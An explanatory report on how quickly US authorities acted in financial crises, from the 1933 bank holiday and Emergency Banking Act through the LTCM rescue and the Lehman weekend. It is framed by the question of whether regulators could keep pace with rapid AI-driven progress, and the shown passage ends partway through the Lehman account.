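# How fast governments rescued the financial system, from 1933 to the 2023 bank failures, and whether an AI regulator could act as fast

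## Bank runs, the bodies that stop them, and how speed is measured

A bank run happens when many depositors or lenders withdraw at once because they fear that others will do so first. A run can destroy a bank within days, and one failure can start runs at other banks. Central banks, finance ministries and legislatures have therefore had to decide, often over a weekend, whether to lend to a failing firm, guarantee its debts, take it over or let it fail. In the United States, the modern record starts in March 1933, when President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country, and extends to March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed two days apart. Some decisions in that period took months, and a few were made quickly but then failed.

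Financial authorities have slow routines and fixed calendars, yet they have sometimes made very large decisions in two days. People who worry about AI therefore ask whether a regulator could respond as quickly to AI acceleration, a sharp speed-up of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. Its extreme form is called an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that, if trends hold until AI systems contribute as much research effort as humans do, AI research effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 percent. They argue this would bring a century of technological progress in under a decade. People and institutions would not speed up to match. At ten times the historical pace, by their calculation, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

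### How a sound bank fails

Banks fund long-term loans with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time. This lets households borrow for a house without the risk that the lender will suddenly demand the money back, while savers can still withdraw their money when they want it. The Nobel Prize's *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (2022) describes this service by its usual name, maturity transformation. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig built the standard model of its dangers in 1983, reprinted as *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (2000). Diamond's *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (2007) restates the model with numbers small enough to check by hand.

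A hundred people deposit $1 each. The bank invests the $100 in projects that pay $2 per dollar if held to the end, but only $1 per dollar if ended early. It promises each depositor $1.28 for withdrawing early or about $1.81 for waiting. Twenty-five depositors will need their money early, though nobody knows in advance which ones. The table shows how the bank's assets change as more people withdraw. The rows for 50 and 57 withdrawals apply Diamond's formula to cases he does not include.

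| Depositors who withdraw early | Assets the bank must liquidate | Value of the rest at the end | What each waiting depositor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $32.00 | $136.00 | $1.81 |
| 50 | $64.00 | $72.00 | $1.44 |
| 57 | $72.96 | $54.08 | $1.26 |
| 79 | $101.12 (more than it has) | nothing | nothing |

If 25 of the 100 depositors withdraw, the bank can pay everyone what it promised. If 50 withdraw, those who wait get less than they were promised, but still more than the $1.28 they could have had by leaving. If more than 56.25 percent withdraw, those who wait get less than those who leave, so anyone who expects that many withdrawals is better off withdrawing too, even if they don't need the money. If all 100 expect a run, all 100 withdraw, and the bank fails although nothing was wrong with its projects.

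Whether depositors stay calm or run, their behavior is self-fulfilling, and a small change of mood is not enough to change it. Calm depositors start to run only when nearly all of them see something and know that the others have seen it too. Diamond points out that a false newspaper story can start a run, because a reader who knows it is false may still expect other readers to act on it. A bank can therefore look safe for a long time and then leave officials very little time to act.

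The bank in the example is short of cash but solvent, meaning that its assets, if left alone, are worth enough to cover what it owes. Whether a bank is solvent determines what kind of rescue can work. Suppose every depositor runs, and the bank liquidates $32 of projects to pay the first 25 and borrows $96 to pay the other 75. Its remaining projects eventually pay $136, so it can repay the $96 and has $40 left for interest. Now suppose the projects were bad and would pay only $1.20 for every dollar instead of $2. Even without a run, the 75 patient depositors would get about $1.09 each instead of $1.81. This bank is insolvent. In a run, it would have only $81.60 to repay the same $96 loan, so the lender would bear the loss after the depositors had been paid in full.

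Officials seldom know whether a bank in trouble is solvent. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve*, a 2020 report on emergency lending, describes how the US central bank had to judge the solvency of several huge firms in 2008 while asset prices were falling and nobody knew whether the fall would last. Three of those firms, the insurer AIG and the banks Citigroup and Bank of America, later returned to profit, but that does not prove they were solvent when they received help.

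Diamond and Dybvig proposed deposit insurance as the remedy. A depositor who trusts a government guarantee has no reason to run, so in theory the insurer never has to pay. The model understates the cost of this insurance because the projects in it carry no risk. When loans can go bad, a bank whose depositors will never run has more room to gamble, as Chicago Booth notes in its account of the model. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else is expected to bear the loss.

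A critique from the Cato Institute goes further and disputes that the model fits American history. According to the critique, many depositors in 1933 thought their banks were sound but withdrew their money because they expected Roosevelt to devalue the dollar and wanted gold before he did. If so, the run was on the currency, and a promise about the banks alone would not have addressed what people feared. The arithmetic above still holds, but it explains how a run makes a bank fail better than it explains why a particular run began.

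### Who can act, and with whose permission

Four kinds of body can intervene, and in the United States each must meet a different set of conditions before it can act. Other countries divide the work differently.

A central bank can act as a lender of last resort, which means it lends to solvent institutions when nobody else will. Congress created the Federal Reserve (the Fed) in 1913 largely to do this for banks. The Fed makes its ordinary loans through the "discount window", where the law limits who may borrow, for how long and against what collateral. To lend to anyone outside those limits, it must use Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which allows emergency lending beyond ordinary banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances".

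Congress added Section 13(3) to the Federal Reserve Act in 1932. The Fed used it to make 123 loans totaling $1.5 million. After 1936, it made no more loans to non-banks under the section until 2008, but the section remained a standing power, meaning the Fed could use it in a crisis without new legislation. The conditions in 2008 were loose. Five of the seven members of the Fed's Board had to find the circumstances unusual and exigent, the borrower had to offer collateral that satisfied the regional Reserve Bank making the loan, and there had to be evidence that other banks would not lend. Under those terms, the Fed lent $29 billion to finance the purchase of troubled assets from the investment bank Bear Stearns and opened an $85 billion credit line for AIG.

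Many in Congress saw the lending as bailouts of single firms, and in 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act rewrote the section. The current text, as the Federal Reserve publishes it, still requires five votes, but the Fed may lend only through a program with "broad-based eligibility". It may not set up a program to save a single company from bankruptcy or to take assets off that company's books, and it may not lend to insolvent borrowers. The Treasury Secretary must approve every program beforehand. Within seven days of authorizing help, the Fed must send two congressional committees its justification, the names of the recipients, the amounts and the expected cost to taxpayers. A 2015 Fed rule tightened these limits by requiring that at least five firms be eligible for a program and that the interest rate be above what the market charges in normal times. One provision allows for haste by letting the available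 Board members approve a loan when there are at least two but fewer than five of them, according to the Federal Reserve's *Emergency Credit* (2024).

The Treasury, the finance ministry, has little money of its own to commit in an emergency. It can pledge part of the Exchange Stabilization Fund, a standing reserve, to cover the Fed's possible losses, as it did with $25 billion in March 2023. Mostly, it gives approvals that other bodies need before they can act. Large sums of new money require majorities in both chambers of Congress and, in practice, the President's signature. As in the example of the two banks, the Congressional Research Service distinguishes firms short of cash, which the Fed's tools suit, from firms short of capital, for which Congress had to create the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) in 2008.

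The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures each depositor up to $250,000 and handles resolution, the legal process by which an authority takes over a failing bank and sells it, runs it or winds it up. A state or federal supervisor closes the bank and names the FDIC as receiver, without going through an ordinary bankruptcy court. Most often, the FDIC then sells some or all of the bank as a business. It can also pay out the insured deposits itself, pass them to another bank, or move deposits into a bridge bank, a temporary bank that keeps services open.

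Since 1991 the least-cost rule has required the FDIC to resolve a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least. Congress imposed the rule after the bank failures of the 1980s, when regulators had often let troubled banks stay open and run up larger losses. Customers with more than $250,000 in a failed bank can lose money, because the FDIC may not protect them if doing so costs the fund more.

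The same law contains the way out. The systemic risk exception lifts the least-cost rule so that the FDIC can protect uninsured depositors, and GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, sets out who must agree:

1. At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board votes for a written recommendation.
2. At least two-thirds of the Fed's Board does the same.
3. The Treasury Secretary consults the President.
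4. The Secretary determines that sticking to the least-cost rule would do serious harm to the economy or the financial system, and that the proposed action would prevent or lessen that harm.

No court or member of Congress has to consent. Afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026), the Secretary must document the decision and notify the relevant committees within three days, the FDIC must recover any loss through a special charge on banks, and GAO must review what happened. A 2026 law also requires the failed bank's regulator to report to Congress on how it had supervised the bank.

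Dodd-Frank narrowed this power too. In 2008 officials had stretched it to cover a guarantee program open to healthy banks, but now they can use it only for a bank already in FDIC receivership. Congress also created a resolution process for large financial companies that are not banks, so that the Fed would no longer need to lend to a company like AIG. The U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* section also requires approval from two-thirds of each board, here counting only the members then serving, before the Treasury Secretary can appoint the FDIC as receiver.

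The least-cost rule may soon get a second exception. On 21 July 2026 the House of Representatives passed a banking bill by 270 votes to 155 (Ripon Advance, *House advances Barr and Hill's Main Street Capital Access Act to Senate*, 2026). One section of the bill is titled "Least Cost Exception". A separate proposal of the same name, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 6547*, would relax the rule to keep the largest banks from growing by taking over failed ones.

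### Where the clock starts

Whether officials acted fast depends on when the count begins. FDIC examiners had repeatedly found weaknesses in Signature Bank's planning for a cash shortage since 2018. GAO found that when the bank was collapsing in March 2023, the authorities completed all the steps of the systemic risk exception in roughly two days. Counting from 2018 instead, the government took about five years to deal with the bank. Similarly, a rescue law passed two weeks after a legislature is asked for new powers looks quick, even if the firms it was meant for had been in trouble for a year.

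A response time therefore means little unless its starting event is stated. It is the time from that event to a public decision, and this report uses three intervals to distinguish different claims about speed.

The interval from warning to acute stage begins with the first documented sign of trouble to reach an authority and ends when the firm will fail within hours or days unless someone acts. It is the hardest of the three intervals to measure fairly, because historians find the warning by working back from a failure, and examiners also write critical reports about banks that survive.

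Most people who praise or blame a rescue are thinking of the time from the acute stage to the decision. This includes any time spent asking a legislature for new powers, so the date of that request should also be recorded. There is no such interval when officials decide before the acute stage, as in January 2009, when they invoked the systemic risk exception for Bank of America in anticipation of market pressure.

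The time from decision to operation ends when the money moves, the guarantee takes effect or the new bank opens. The FDIC had Signature's deposits in a bridge bank by 13 March 2023, a day after the decision. Other measures took longer, and some of the Fed's 2008 lending programs did not start on the day they were announced. Some decisions are never carried out. The authorities have invoked the systemic risk exception six times, and in three of those cases, according to the Congressional Research Service, the planned action never happened. One was a government-backed sale of Wachovia, then the fourth-largest US bank, to Citigroup. After the FDIC had accepted that deal, Wells Fargo offered to buy Wachovia without FDIC help.

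## The 1933 bank holiday and the Emergency Banking Act

On 6 March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States. On 9 March Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act to reopen them, and the first banks opened again on 13 March. In the three weeks before Roosevelt acted, bank closures had spread from Michigan to most of the country while the federal government failed to agree on a response.

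Francis Gloyd Awalt was acting Comptroller of the Currency, the regulator of nationally chartered banks, under President Herbert Hoover and then under Roosevelt. His *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933* (1969) records who met in which office, what drafts they had and what they argued about. Some of this is recorded nowhere else, which makes the memoir valuable but hard to check. Awalt wrote it in 1958, 25 years after the events, and he gets dates wrong, such as calling 5 March a Monday when it was a Sunday. Henry Ford II, who read the account of Detroit for the editors, disputed the size it gives for the Ford deposits. The official texts are safer for dates and hours. The main ones are in *Presidential Proclamations, Federal Legislation, Executive Orders, Regulations, and other Documents* (1933) and the Congressional Record (1933), the transcript of Congress's debates.

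### Detroit

Depositors had been draining Detroit's banks since 1930. By January 1933 the banks were losing $2.5 million to $3 million a week in deposits, and the Union Guardian Trust Company had few assets left to borrow against. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a federal lender that had opened in 1932, was ready to lend more as part of a larger plan. The plan required Henry Ford to let the trust company's other creditors collect before his own company, which had $7.5 million on deposit there.

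On 13 February, Commerce Secretary Roy Chapin and Treasury Under Secretary Arthur Ballantine went to Ford's office to persuade him. Ford refused, and said that if the trust company did not open the next morning, he would also withdraw his money from First National, the main bank of Detroit's other large banking group. Ballantine warned him that hardly any bank in Michigan could survive that. Ford replied that the crash had to come, and that it might be a good thing if it put people back to work sooner.

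A senator then telephoned Ford while Awalt listened in, and Ford gave the same answer. Awalt told the officials in Washington that he would not let Detroit's two big national banks open in the morning, because Ford would withdraw his money at the expense of the other depositors. At about 1 a.m. on 14 February, Michigan's governor closed the state's banks for eight days, and later extended the closure.

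Awalt writes in his memoir that he had argued against a state holiday because he was sure it would spread. His memoir is weak evidence that he foresaw this, but there is good evidence from other sources that the closure did spread.

### Twenty days without a national decision

In *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, the economist William Silber (2009) uses newspaper reports and weekly currency figures to trace how the crisis spread. The governors of Ohio and Indiana publicly ruled out a bank holiday, but Maryland's governor announced one on 24 February. Currency in circulation rose from $5.56 billion on 15 February to $7.25 billion on 8 March as people withdrew cash from banks.

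Historians disagree about how many states had closed their banks by the time Roosevelt acted, partly because some governors avoided the word "holiday". Indiana, for example, declared no holiday but let its banks limit withdrawals to a tenth of one percent of a deposit. An Associated Press list for 4 March, which counts the District of Columbia as a state, shows banks closed in 28 states, some or most banks closed in 10, and withdrawals restricted in 11.

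On 25 February Congress let the Comptroller impose on national banks whatever restrictions a state could impose on its own banks. This helped national banks match the restrictions on nearby state banks, but governors still decided how fast to act.

The law required each Federal Reserve Bank to hold gold worth 40 percent of the paper money it issued, and people at home and abroad were exchanging dollars for gold. On 1 March George Harrison, the head of the New York Reserve Bank, told Washington that his bank's gold reserve had fallen below the legal minimum. The Federal Reserve Board reluctantly offered to consider suspending the requirement for 30 days. Harrison answered that only a national bank holiday would stop the gold from leaving. According to Jabaily's *Bank Holiday of 1933*, Hoover was then refusing to meet his Treasury Secretary, Ogden Mills, or the Board's chairman, Eugene Meyer.

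The President's one possible source of authority was Section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which let him regulate or prohibit dealings in foreign exchange and the export or hoarding of gold and currency. Congress had passed the law for the First World War, and the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Emergency Powers* (1996) notes that the law's terms seemed to limit it to wartime.

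Government lawyers had known about the clause for months. Awalt recalls that in June 1932 a member of the Federal Reserve Board asked the Board's lawyer, Walter Wyatt, for a memorandum on whether the government could stop gold exports or hoarding. Meyer told Wyatt to answer orally, because Hoover was so jittery that he might use the power if he saw in writing that he had it. Mills asked Wyatt the same question that autumn and learned that the Act could be used for this. If the story is true, officials deliberately kept this advice off paper, so historians have little evidence besides recollection.

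At about 10 p.m. on 2 March the Board met to consider a letter from Hoover, who asked for its opinion on a bank holiday under the 1917 Act and for a draft proclamation. Two of its members still thought a ban on withdrawals for hoarding would be enough. Mills said Hoover would close the banks for three days if Roosevelt, who would take office on 4 March, first agreed to call Congress into special session. Hoover's attorney general had advised him that the authority was a mere "shoe string", and that he should use it only if everyone consented and emergency legislation would follow. Hoover feared a closure without a law to support it might be fatal.

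Roosevelt thought Hoover already had all the authority he needed. He suggested that Hoover close the banks until noon on Saturday, 4 March, after which Roosevelt would take responsibility, but he would promise nothing before then. Both men were in Washington, but they negotiated through Mills and William Woodin, Roosevelt's choice for Treasury Secretary, who was still in New York. Mills telephoned Woodin, who telephoned Roosevelt at his Washington hotel and then called Mills back, and Mills consulted Hoover. At 2 a.m. Mills tried to reach Hoover again and learned that he had gone to bed.

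The New York Reserve Bank lost more than $200 million in gold and $150 million in currency on 3 March. Officials prepared a proclamation and drafted a joint resolution as an alternative, which Congress could pass that night, but the Senate adjourned without acting on it. The Board's letter urging Hoover to act reached him at about 2 a.m. on 4 March. By then Mills had told the Board that Hoover would not declare a holiday, and Meyer's staff were telephoning state governors instead. The governor of Pennsylvania was in Washington and did not answer his telephone or his door, so they sent a fire engine to wake him. New York, Illinois and other states declared holidays before the banks were due to open, and all twelve Federal Reserve Banks stayed shut.

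Both leaders had reasons for their positions, though Awalt's account makes them look stubborn. Hoover had legal advice that his power was doubtful, and Roosevelt had no power at all. Awalt did not take part in either man's private deliberations, so he can report the terms they offered each other but not whether politics or law mattered more to them.

### The closure and the plan

Roosevelt signed the bank holiday proclamation at 1 a.m. on Monday, 6 March, about a day and a half after taking the oath. The signed text gives that hour and covers 6 to 9 March, although Silber dates the proclamation to 5 March and Awalt to late on 6 March, with effect from 4 March. The proclamation suspended all banking business except what the Treasury Secretary permitted. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve Board had drafted it for Hoover, and Roosevelt's attorney general approved it with minor changes.

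Closing the banks was relatively easy because governors had already shut or restricted most of them. Officials then had to decide which banks could reopen and where those banks would get cash to meet withdrawals.

Mills had started on this after breakfast on 4 March, in his last hours as Treasury Secretary. That afternoon he dictated an outline to Awalt and Emanuel Goldenweiser, a Federal Reserve economist, and sent it to Woodin. It sorted banks into three classes:

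- **Class A** banks could meet every demand for cash and could reopen at once.
- **Class B** banks needed support, such as new capital or a cut in what they owed depositors.
- **Class C** banks could not reopen at all, or only after reorganization.

Awalt estimated that about 2,200 of the 5,938 national banks (37 percent) belonged in Class A. He later judged that estimate about 400 banks too low. Examiners had inspected most national banks twice a year, but conditions had changed since their last visits. Officials in Washington knew much less about state banks, especially those outside the Federal Reserve System.

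Woodin held a large conference of bankers, legislators and officials on 5 March, but they agreed only on the holiday. The talks were still making no progress at midday on 6 March, so Mills, now a private citizen, took a few people into his office to write a definite plan. He first proposed that banks short of cash issue scrip, a temporary substitute for money. Goldenweiser suggested using the Federal Reserve instead. Banks would borrow from it against whatever sound assets they had, and it would issue new notes against the loans. The group had settled the plan by 2:30 a.m. on 7 March.

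Woodin told one of Roosevelt's advisers that the idea of using the Federal Reserve came to him while he was playing his guitar. Awalt says it was in the outline Mills had sent on 4 March, though he also describes Goldenweiser suggesting it two days later. These recollections can establish that the group turned from scrip to Federal Reserve notes, but they are much less reliable about whose idea it was.

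Congress's drafting staff then worked with Ballantine and Wyatt, who had both served under Hoover, to turn the plan into a bill. Awalt already had a complete bill for reorganizing failed banks in his safe. He and Wyatt had written it because a few creditors could block a reorganization that nearly everyone else wanted. The safe also held a draft allowing national banks to sell preferred stock, shares that receive dividends before ordinary shares do. Franklin Fort, a New Jersey banker, had proposed this to Hoover in March 1932. Awalt's predecessor had objected that another bank-aid law would alarm the public, and the RFC's directors were lukewarm when Fort and Awalt raised the idea again in January 1933. The two drafts became Titles II and III of the Act.

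### One day in Congress

Roosevelt briefed congressional leaders at the White House on the evening of 8 March and sent his message to Congress the next day. In the House, the majority leader asked for 40 minutes of debate and no amendments, and nobody objected. The Republican leader, Bertrand Snell, called it entirely out of the ordinary to pass a bill that, as far as he knew, was not in print, but he urged his party not to object because "the house is burning down". Robert Luce, a Republican on the banking committee, said no one could grasp the bill by hearing it read aloud. He had filed his own preferred stock proposal a few hours earlier, unaware that the bill already contained one. The House passed the bill without a roll call. Ernest Lundeen of Minnesota complained that fifteen members had stood to demand a roll call, too few to force one.

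The 40-minute limit applied only to the House. The Senate returned to ordinary business after 4:15 p.m. and finished before Roosevelt signed the Act at 8:30 p.m., so it debated for at most about four hours. Few senators had a copy of the bill. Huey Long of Louisiana said he had been trying "all night and all day" to learn what was in it. The Senate rejected his amendment to let the President bring state banks into the Federal Reserve System. Robert La Follette of Wisconsin warned that strong banks, backed by government credit, would buy weak ones cheaply. Carter Glass of Virginia, who sponsored the bill, called its expansion of Federal Reserve credit "almost shocking" but asked his colleagues to pass the bill.

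Glass and others said Congress had to hurry because the closure would expire at midnight and banks had to open safely the next day. That evening Roosevelt extended the closure until further notice, and the first banks opened four days later. The deadline still had some legal force, because he based the extension on section 5(b) as Congress had just amended it. Without the new Act, he would have had to rely on the old wording again.

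The Act has five titles:

| Title | What it did |
|---|---|
| I | Approved everything the President and the Treasury Secretary had done under section 5(b) since 4 March. Extended section 5(b) to peacetime emergencies. Let the Treasury call in privately held gold and decide what business Federal Reserve member banks could do. |
| II | Let the Comptroller put a conservator in charge of a troubled national bank. Made a reorganization binding on everyone once creditors holding 75 percent of the bank's debts, or owners of two-thirds of its stock, consented (both groups where the law required both). |
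| III | Let national banks issue preferred stock, and let the RFC buy it from national or state banks. |
| IV | Let Reserve Banks issue notes against the full face value of government bonds, or 90 percent of the estimated value of other paper. Let them lend to member banks that had run out of the usual collateral. |
| V | Provided $2 million to carry out the Act. |

Awalt, the only witness before the Senate committee, said he could open about 2,600 national banks without the law and 5,300 with it. By his estimate, Titles II to IV doubled the number of banks that could reopen. Title I repaired the legal basis of the closure after the fact. Glass told the Senate that some members thought most of the bank proclamations "invalid and unconstitutional", and Alben Barkley of Kentucky questioned whether the President could close state banks.

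Presidents later used the peacetime power in section 5(b) for purposes other than banking, including economic sanctions against Cuba, China, North Korea and North Vietnam. In 1976, the National Emergencies Act required presidents to declare each new emergency publicly, name the powers they meant to use and renew the declaration every year. In 1977, Congress restricted section 5(b) to wartime and created a separate sanctions power for threats that come wholly or largely from abroad. The Treasury formally canceled Roosevelt's 1933 proclamations in 1982. A president who wanted to close the banks in peacetime today would need another legal basis.

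### Choosing the banks

Officials began sorting the banks before Congress met. In the early hours of 8 March, Awalt telegraphed the twelve chief national bank examiners and asked for a list of every national bank, in groups, by 6 p.m. A lawyer spent that night sticking colored pins into a map to show where the sound banks were. The Class A banks were fairly well spread out, but the country clearly could not function on them alone. After the Act passed, officials widened the test to include most banks that were solvent and had assets the Federal Reserve would lend against. They expected to supply any missing capital later.

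On 11 March Roosevelt announced that banks in the twelve Federal Reserve cities would reopen on Monday, 13 March, those in about 250 cities with clearing houses on Tuesday, and the rest on Wednesday. Staggering the reopening gave the government time to ship currency. Member banks needed a license from the Treasury to reopen. The government left state banks outside the Federal Reserve System to their state regulators. Awalt and others thought this was a mistake, but federal officials knew too little about those banks to judge them in time.

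Woodin and Awalt wanted each Reserve Bank to recommend which banks in its district would reopen. A Reserve Bank that had vouched for a bank could hardly refuse to lend to it if a run resumed. Meyer and his staff objected that the responsibility belonged to the Treasury, and the dispute grew bitter before the Treasury won. On 11 March, Woodin telegraphed Harrison a promise that the administration would ask Congress to cover any losses the Reserve Banks made on emergency loans, as Greene recounts in *Emergency Banking Act of 1933*.

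The hardest case was the Bank of America in California, which owed its depositors more than $600 million. In July 1932 an examiner had written that continued bad conditions and the existing management would endanger it. A newer report did not show that it was insolvent, and Awalt thought keeping it shut would be disastrous for the whole West. The head of the San Francisco Reserve Bank refused to recommend reopening it. Woodin and Awalt began arguing with him by telephone at about 6 p.m., and he gave in at about 2 a.m.

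On 11 March, the day before his radio address, Roosevelt read it to Awalt and two others. It promised that only sound banks would open. Awalt called it a fine speech and began to object, but Roosevelt cut him off. Awalt managed to say that there might be some exceptions because of the hurry. Roosevelt told him they were going to open only sound banks, and Awalt dropped the subject. On the evening of 12 March, Roosevelt told the country that money was safer in a reopened bank than under a mattress.

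Most histories credit the speech with restoring confidence. Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2021), in *The Logic and Legitimacy of Bank Supervision*, argue that it could not have worked alone. In their account, federal supervisors had identified troubled banks throughout the early 1930s but could not close them. Roosevelt gave them that power during the holiday, and because they kept some banks shut, people could believe the others were sound. Awalt's memoir supports part of this. Nobody could have sorted thousands of banks in a few days without examiners' reports already on file. The memoir also shows the limits of the supervisors' judgment, since they disagreed about one of the largest banks and Awalt doubted that every choice was right. Silber puts more weight on the new currency, which he argues amounted to a guarantee of every deposit in a reopened bank. The runs did not resume, and both mechanisms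 could have contributed.

### What the fast week depended on

The main intervals in 1933 were:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan closure, about 1 a.m. on 14 February | National closure, 1 a.m. on 6 March | 20 days |
| New York's gold warning, 1 March | National closure | about 5 days |
| Roosevelt takes office, noon on 4 March | National closure | 37 hours |
| National closure | Act signed, 8:30 p.m. on 9 March | under 4 days |
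| Act signed | First banks reopen, 13 March | about 3½ days |

The 20 days were lost because nobody who held the power to act would use it on doubtful legal authority without the other side's consent, not because officials were still working out what to do. Wyatt had found the legal clause in 1932, the bills for Titles II and III were in Awalt's safe, and a proclamation was ready before Hoover left office. The need for consent ended at noon on 4 March, when Roosevelt took office with a friendly majority in Congress.

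Hoover might not have been able to get the same law in February. Awalt thought Congress gave Roosevelt most of what he asked for, then and for many days afterwards, largely because of the shock of the closure. Legislators passed the bill unread because of the emergency, and three weeks earlier they might have wanted to read it first.

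## Private rescues arranged by the New York Fed: LTCM in 1998 and Lehman Brothers in 2008

In September 1998 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York invited the main creditors of a failing investment fund, Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), to its offices. By the following evening the creditors had agreed to buy most of the fund. In September 2008 officials tried the same method with the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which filed for bankruptcy after one weekend of talks. Officials offered no public money either time. Calling a meeting requires no new law or formal finding of an emergency, so this can be a very quick way to arrange a rescue. However, the invited firms can refuse, and the deal may need the consent of people who are not at the meeting.

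### LTCM's borrowing and losses

LTCM ran a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment pool for wealthy investors. Its partners included two Nobel laureates and a former vice chairman of the Fed's Board. The fund bet that unusually wide gaps between related prices, such as those of corporate and government bonds, would narrow. It borrowed heavily to increase its profits, and earned about 40 percent a year in 1995 and 1996.

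A working group of US regulators reconstructed LTCM's finances in the CFTC's *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management*. At the end of 1997 the fund returned $2.7 billion to its investors but apparently kept its bets the same size. On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the ruble and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors around the world sold risky assets and bought safe ones, so the price gaps between them widened in many markets at once. LTCM lost $1.8 billion that month. By 31 August it had $2.3 billion of its own capital and more than $125 billion of assets, or about $54 of assets for every dollar of capital. If those assets had lost another 2 percent of their value, LTCM would have had no capital left.

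### What officials learned at the fund

The Fed had no authority over LTCM, but the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, had some. In March 1998 the CFTC received a financial report that showed the fund's heavy borrowing and its large positions in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. The CFTC saw nothing in the report to question, according to GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999).

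The New York Fed's president, William McDonough (1998), later gave Congress an almost hour-by-hour account of what followed. Early in September, LTCM's partners told him that they were in difficulty and looking for new capital. They had still not found any by Friday 18 September, when they offered to show his staff the fund's positions. Peter Fisher, who ran the New York Fed's markets group, visited LTCM on Sunday with Gary Gensler, an assistant Treasury secretary. They learned that LTCM's positions were much larger than other traders imagined, and that it was struggling to reduce them. They also learned which firms had the most to lose.

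The officials who visited LTCM relied on what its partners told them. GAO's *Responses to Questions Concerning Long-Term Capital Management and Related Events* (2000) found that Fed officials neither examined the fund's books nor did their own analysis. They had little time, because LTCM could have defaulted as early as Wednesday 23 September.

A bankruptcy court normally stops creditors from seizing a failed firm's assets, but US law exempts many derivatives contracts, so LTCM's creditors could have ended their contracts and sold the collateral immediately. LTCM estimated that its 17 largest trading partners would lose a total of $3 billion to $5 billion. McDonough said those losses alone would not have justified his involvement, but he feared that a rush to sell would shut down some credit markets for a day or more and make borrowing more expensive for businesses.

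Officials did not think a wider collapse was likely. *Some Lessons on the Rescue of Long-Term Capital Management* (Haubrich 2007) recounts that the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, put the probability "significantly below 50 percent" but still high enough to worry him.

### Buffett's offer and the consortium

Early on Tuesday 22 September, Fisher met with Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan. The Swiss bank UBS joined later. Two working groups studied whether firms could take over LTCM's bonds and shares directly, and concluded that they could not. A third drafted a recapitalization plan, in which the creditors would invest new equity so that LTCM could absorb its losses. That evening the four firms presented the plan to a larger group, which agreed to meet again at 10 a.m. the next day.

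Just before that meeting, McDonough heard that other investors were about to bid, and he suspended the talks. At about 11:30 a.m., Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, the insurer AIG and Goldman Sachs jointly offered LTCM $250 million for its assets. The offer expired at 12:30 p.m. The three planned to put $4 billion into the partnership that would buy and control the assets. Goldman was both a bidder and a leading member of the group working on the alternative.

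There are several accounts of why Buffett's bid lapsed. LTCM officials told GAO that they could not get their investors' required approval in an hour, and that Berkshire's representatives could not change the terms. The journalist Roger Lowenstein, whom Haubrich cites, wrote that the bid named the management company, which did not own the portfolio. Kevin Dowd, a critic of the rescue, argued that the partners refused because they expected better terms from the creditors. Buffett's bid would apparently have left them with nothing, while the creditors' plan left the old owners 10 percent. McDonough testified that he had warned LTCM that the creditors might never agree. The legal obstacle may have been real, but the partners had little reason to look for a way around it.

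The creditors resumed their meeting shortly after 1 p.m. and talked for about five hours. Fourteen firms then agreed to invest about $3.6 billion for 90 percent of the fund. Eleven paid about $300 million each, Société Générale paid $125 million, and Paribas and Lehman Brothers paid $100 million each. Bear Stearns and Crédit Agricole refused to join. The firms signed the agreement and paid on 28 September, and LTCM had returned their investment by December 1999.

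McDonough told Congress that no Fed official had pressured anyone. GAO found no direct pressure either, but noted that a call from the Fed can be hard for a bank to ignore. At least 10 of the 14 firms had applications before the Fed at the time or later, including requests to approve mergers. Bear Stearns also did business with the Fed, but it still refused.

### The Lehman weekend

Lehman was a much bigger problem, with reported assets of about $600 billion. Investors had worried about it since March 2008, when JPMorgan Chase bought Bear Stearns with the Fed's help. In *Nonbank Financial Institutions*, Alvarez and Dudley (2018) describe a test the Fed and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ran in June, which showed that Lehman could not survive even a milder version of what had happened to Bear Stearns. Both men worked for the Fed during the crisis, Scott Alvarez as the Board's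 general counsel and William Dudley as head of the New York Fed's markets group, so they have inside knowledge of the decisions but are also defending them.

A run on Lehman began in the week of 8 September, after a Korean bank decided not to invest. On Friday 12 September, the Treasury, the Fed and the SEC called the leaders of the major financial firms to the New York Fed. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson took charge of the talks. Lehman's accounts showed $28 billion of shareholders' equity, but banking experts who met at the New York Fed that afternoon could not agree whether the firm was solvent, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress created to investigate the crisis.

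Over the weekend, possible buyers examined Lehman's books while the other firms discussed paying for the assets a buyer would not take. Bank of America estimated that Lehman was carrying $60 billion to $70 billion of assets at well above their likely value. By Saturday afternoon it had given up on Lehman and preferred to buy Merrill Lynch. The British bank Barclays was still interested, provided it could leave behind the riskiest assets, which the other firms tentatively agreed to fund.

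The plan failed on Sunday because Lehman had no guarantor for the period between the announcement of the sale and its completion. Without a guarantee that they would be paid if the sale fell through, Lehman's trading partners would stop dealing with it on Monday morning. JPMorgan had solved this problem for Bear Stearns by guaranteeing its obligations. Stock exchange rules in London required Barclays to hold a shareholder vote before giving such an open-ended guarantee. The vote would take 30 to 60 days, and British regulators refused to waive it. Barclays asked the Fed to guarantee Lehman's trading in the meantime, but the Fed replied that it had no legal power to make an unlimited commitment.

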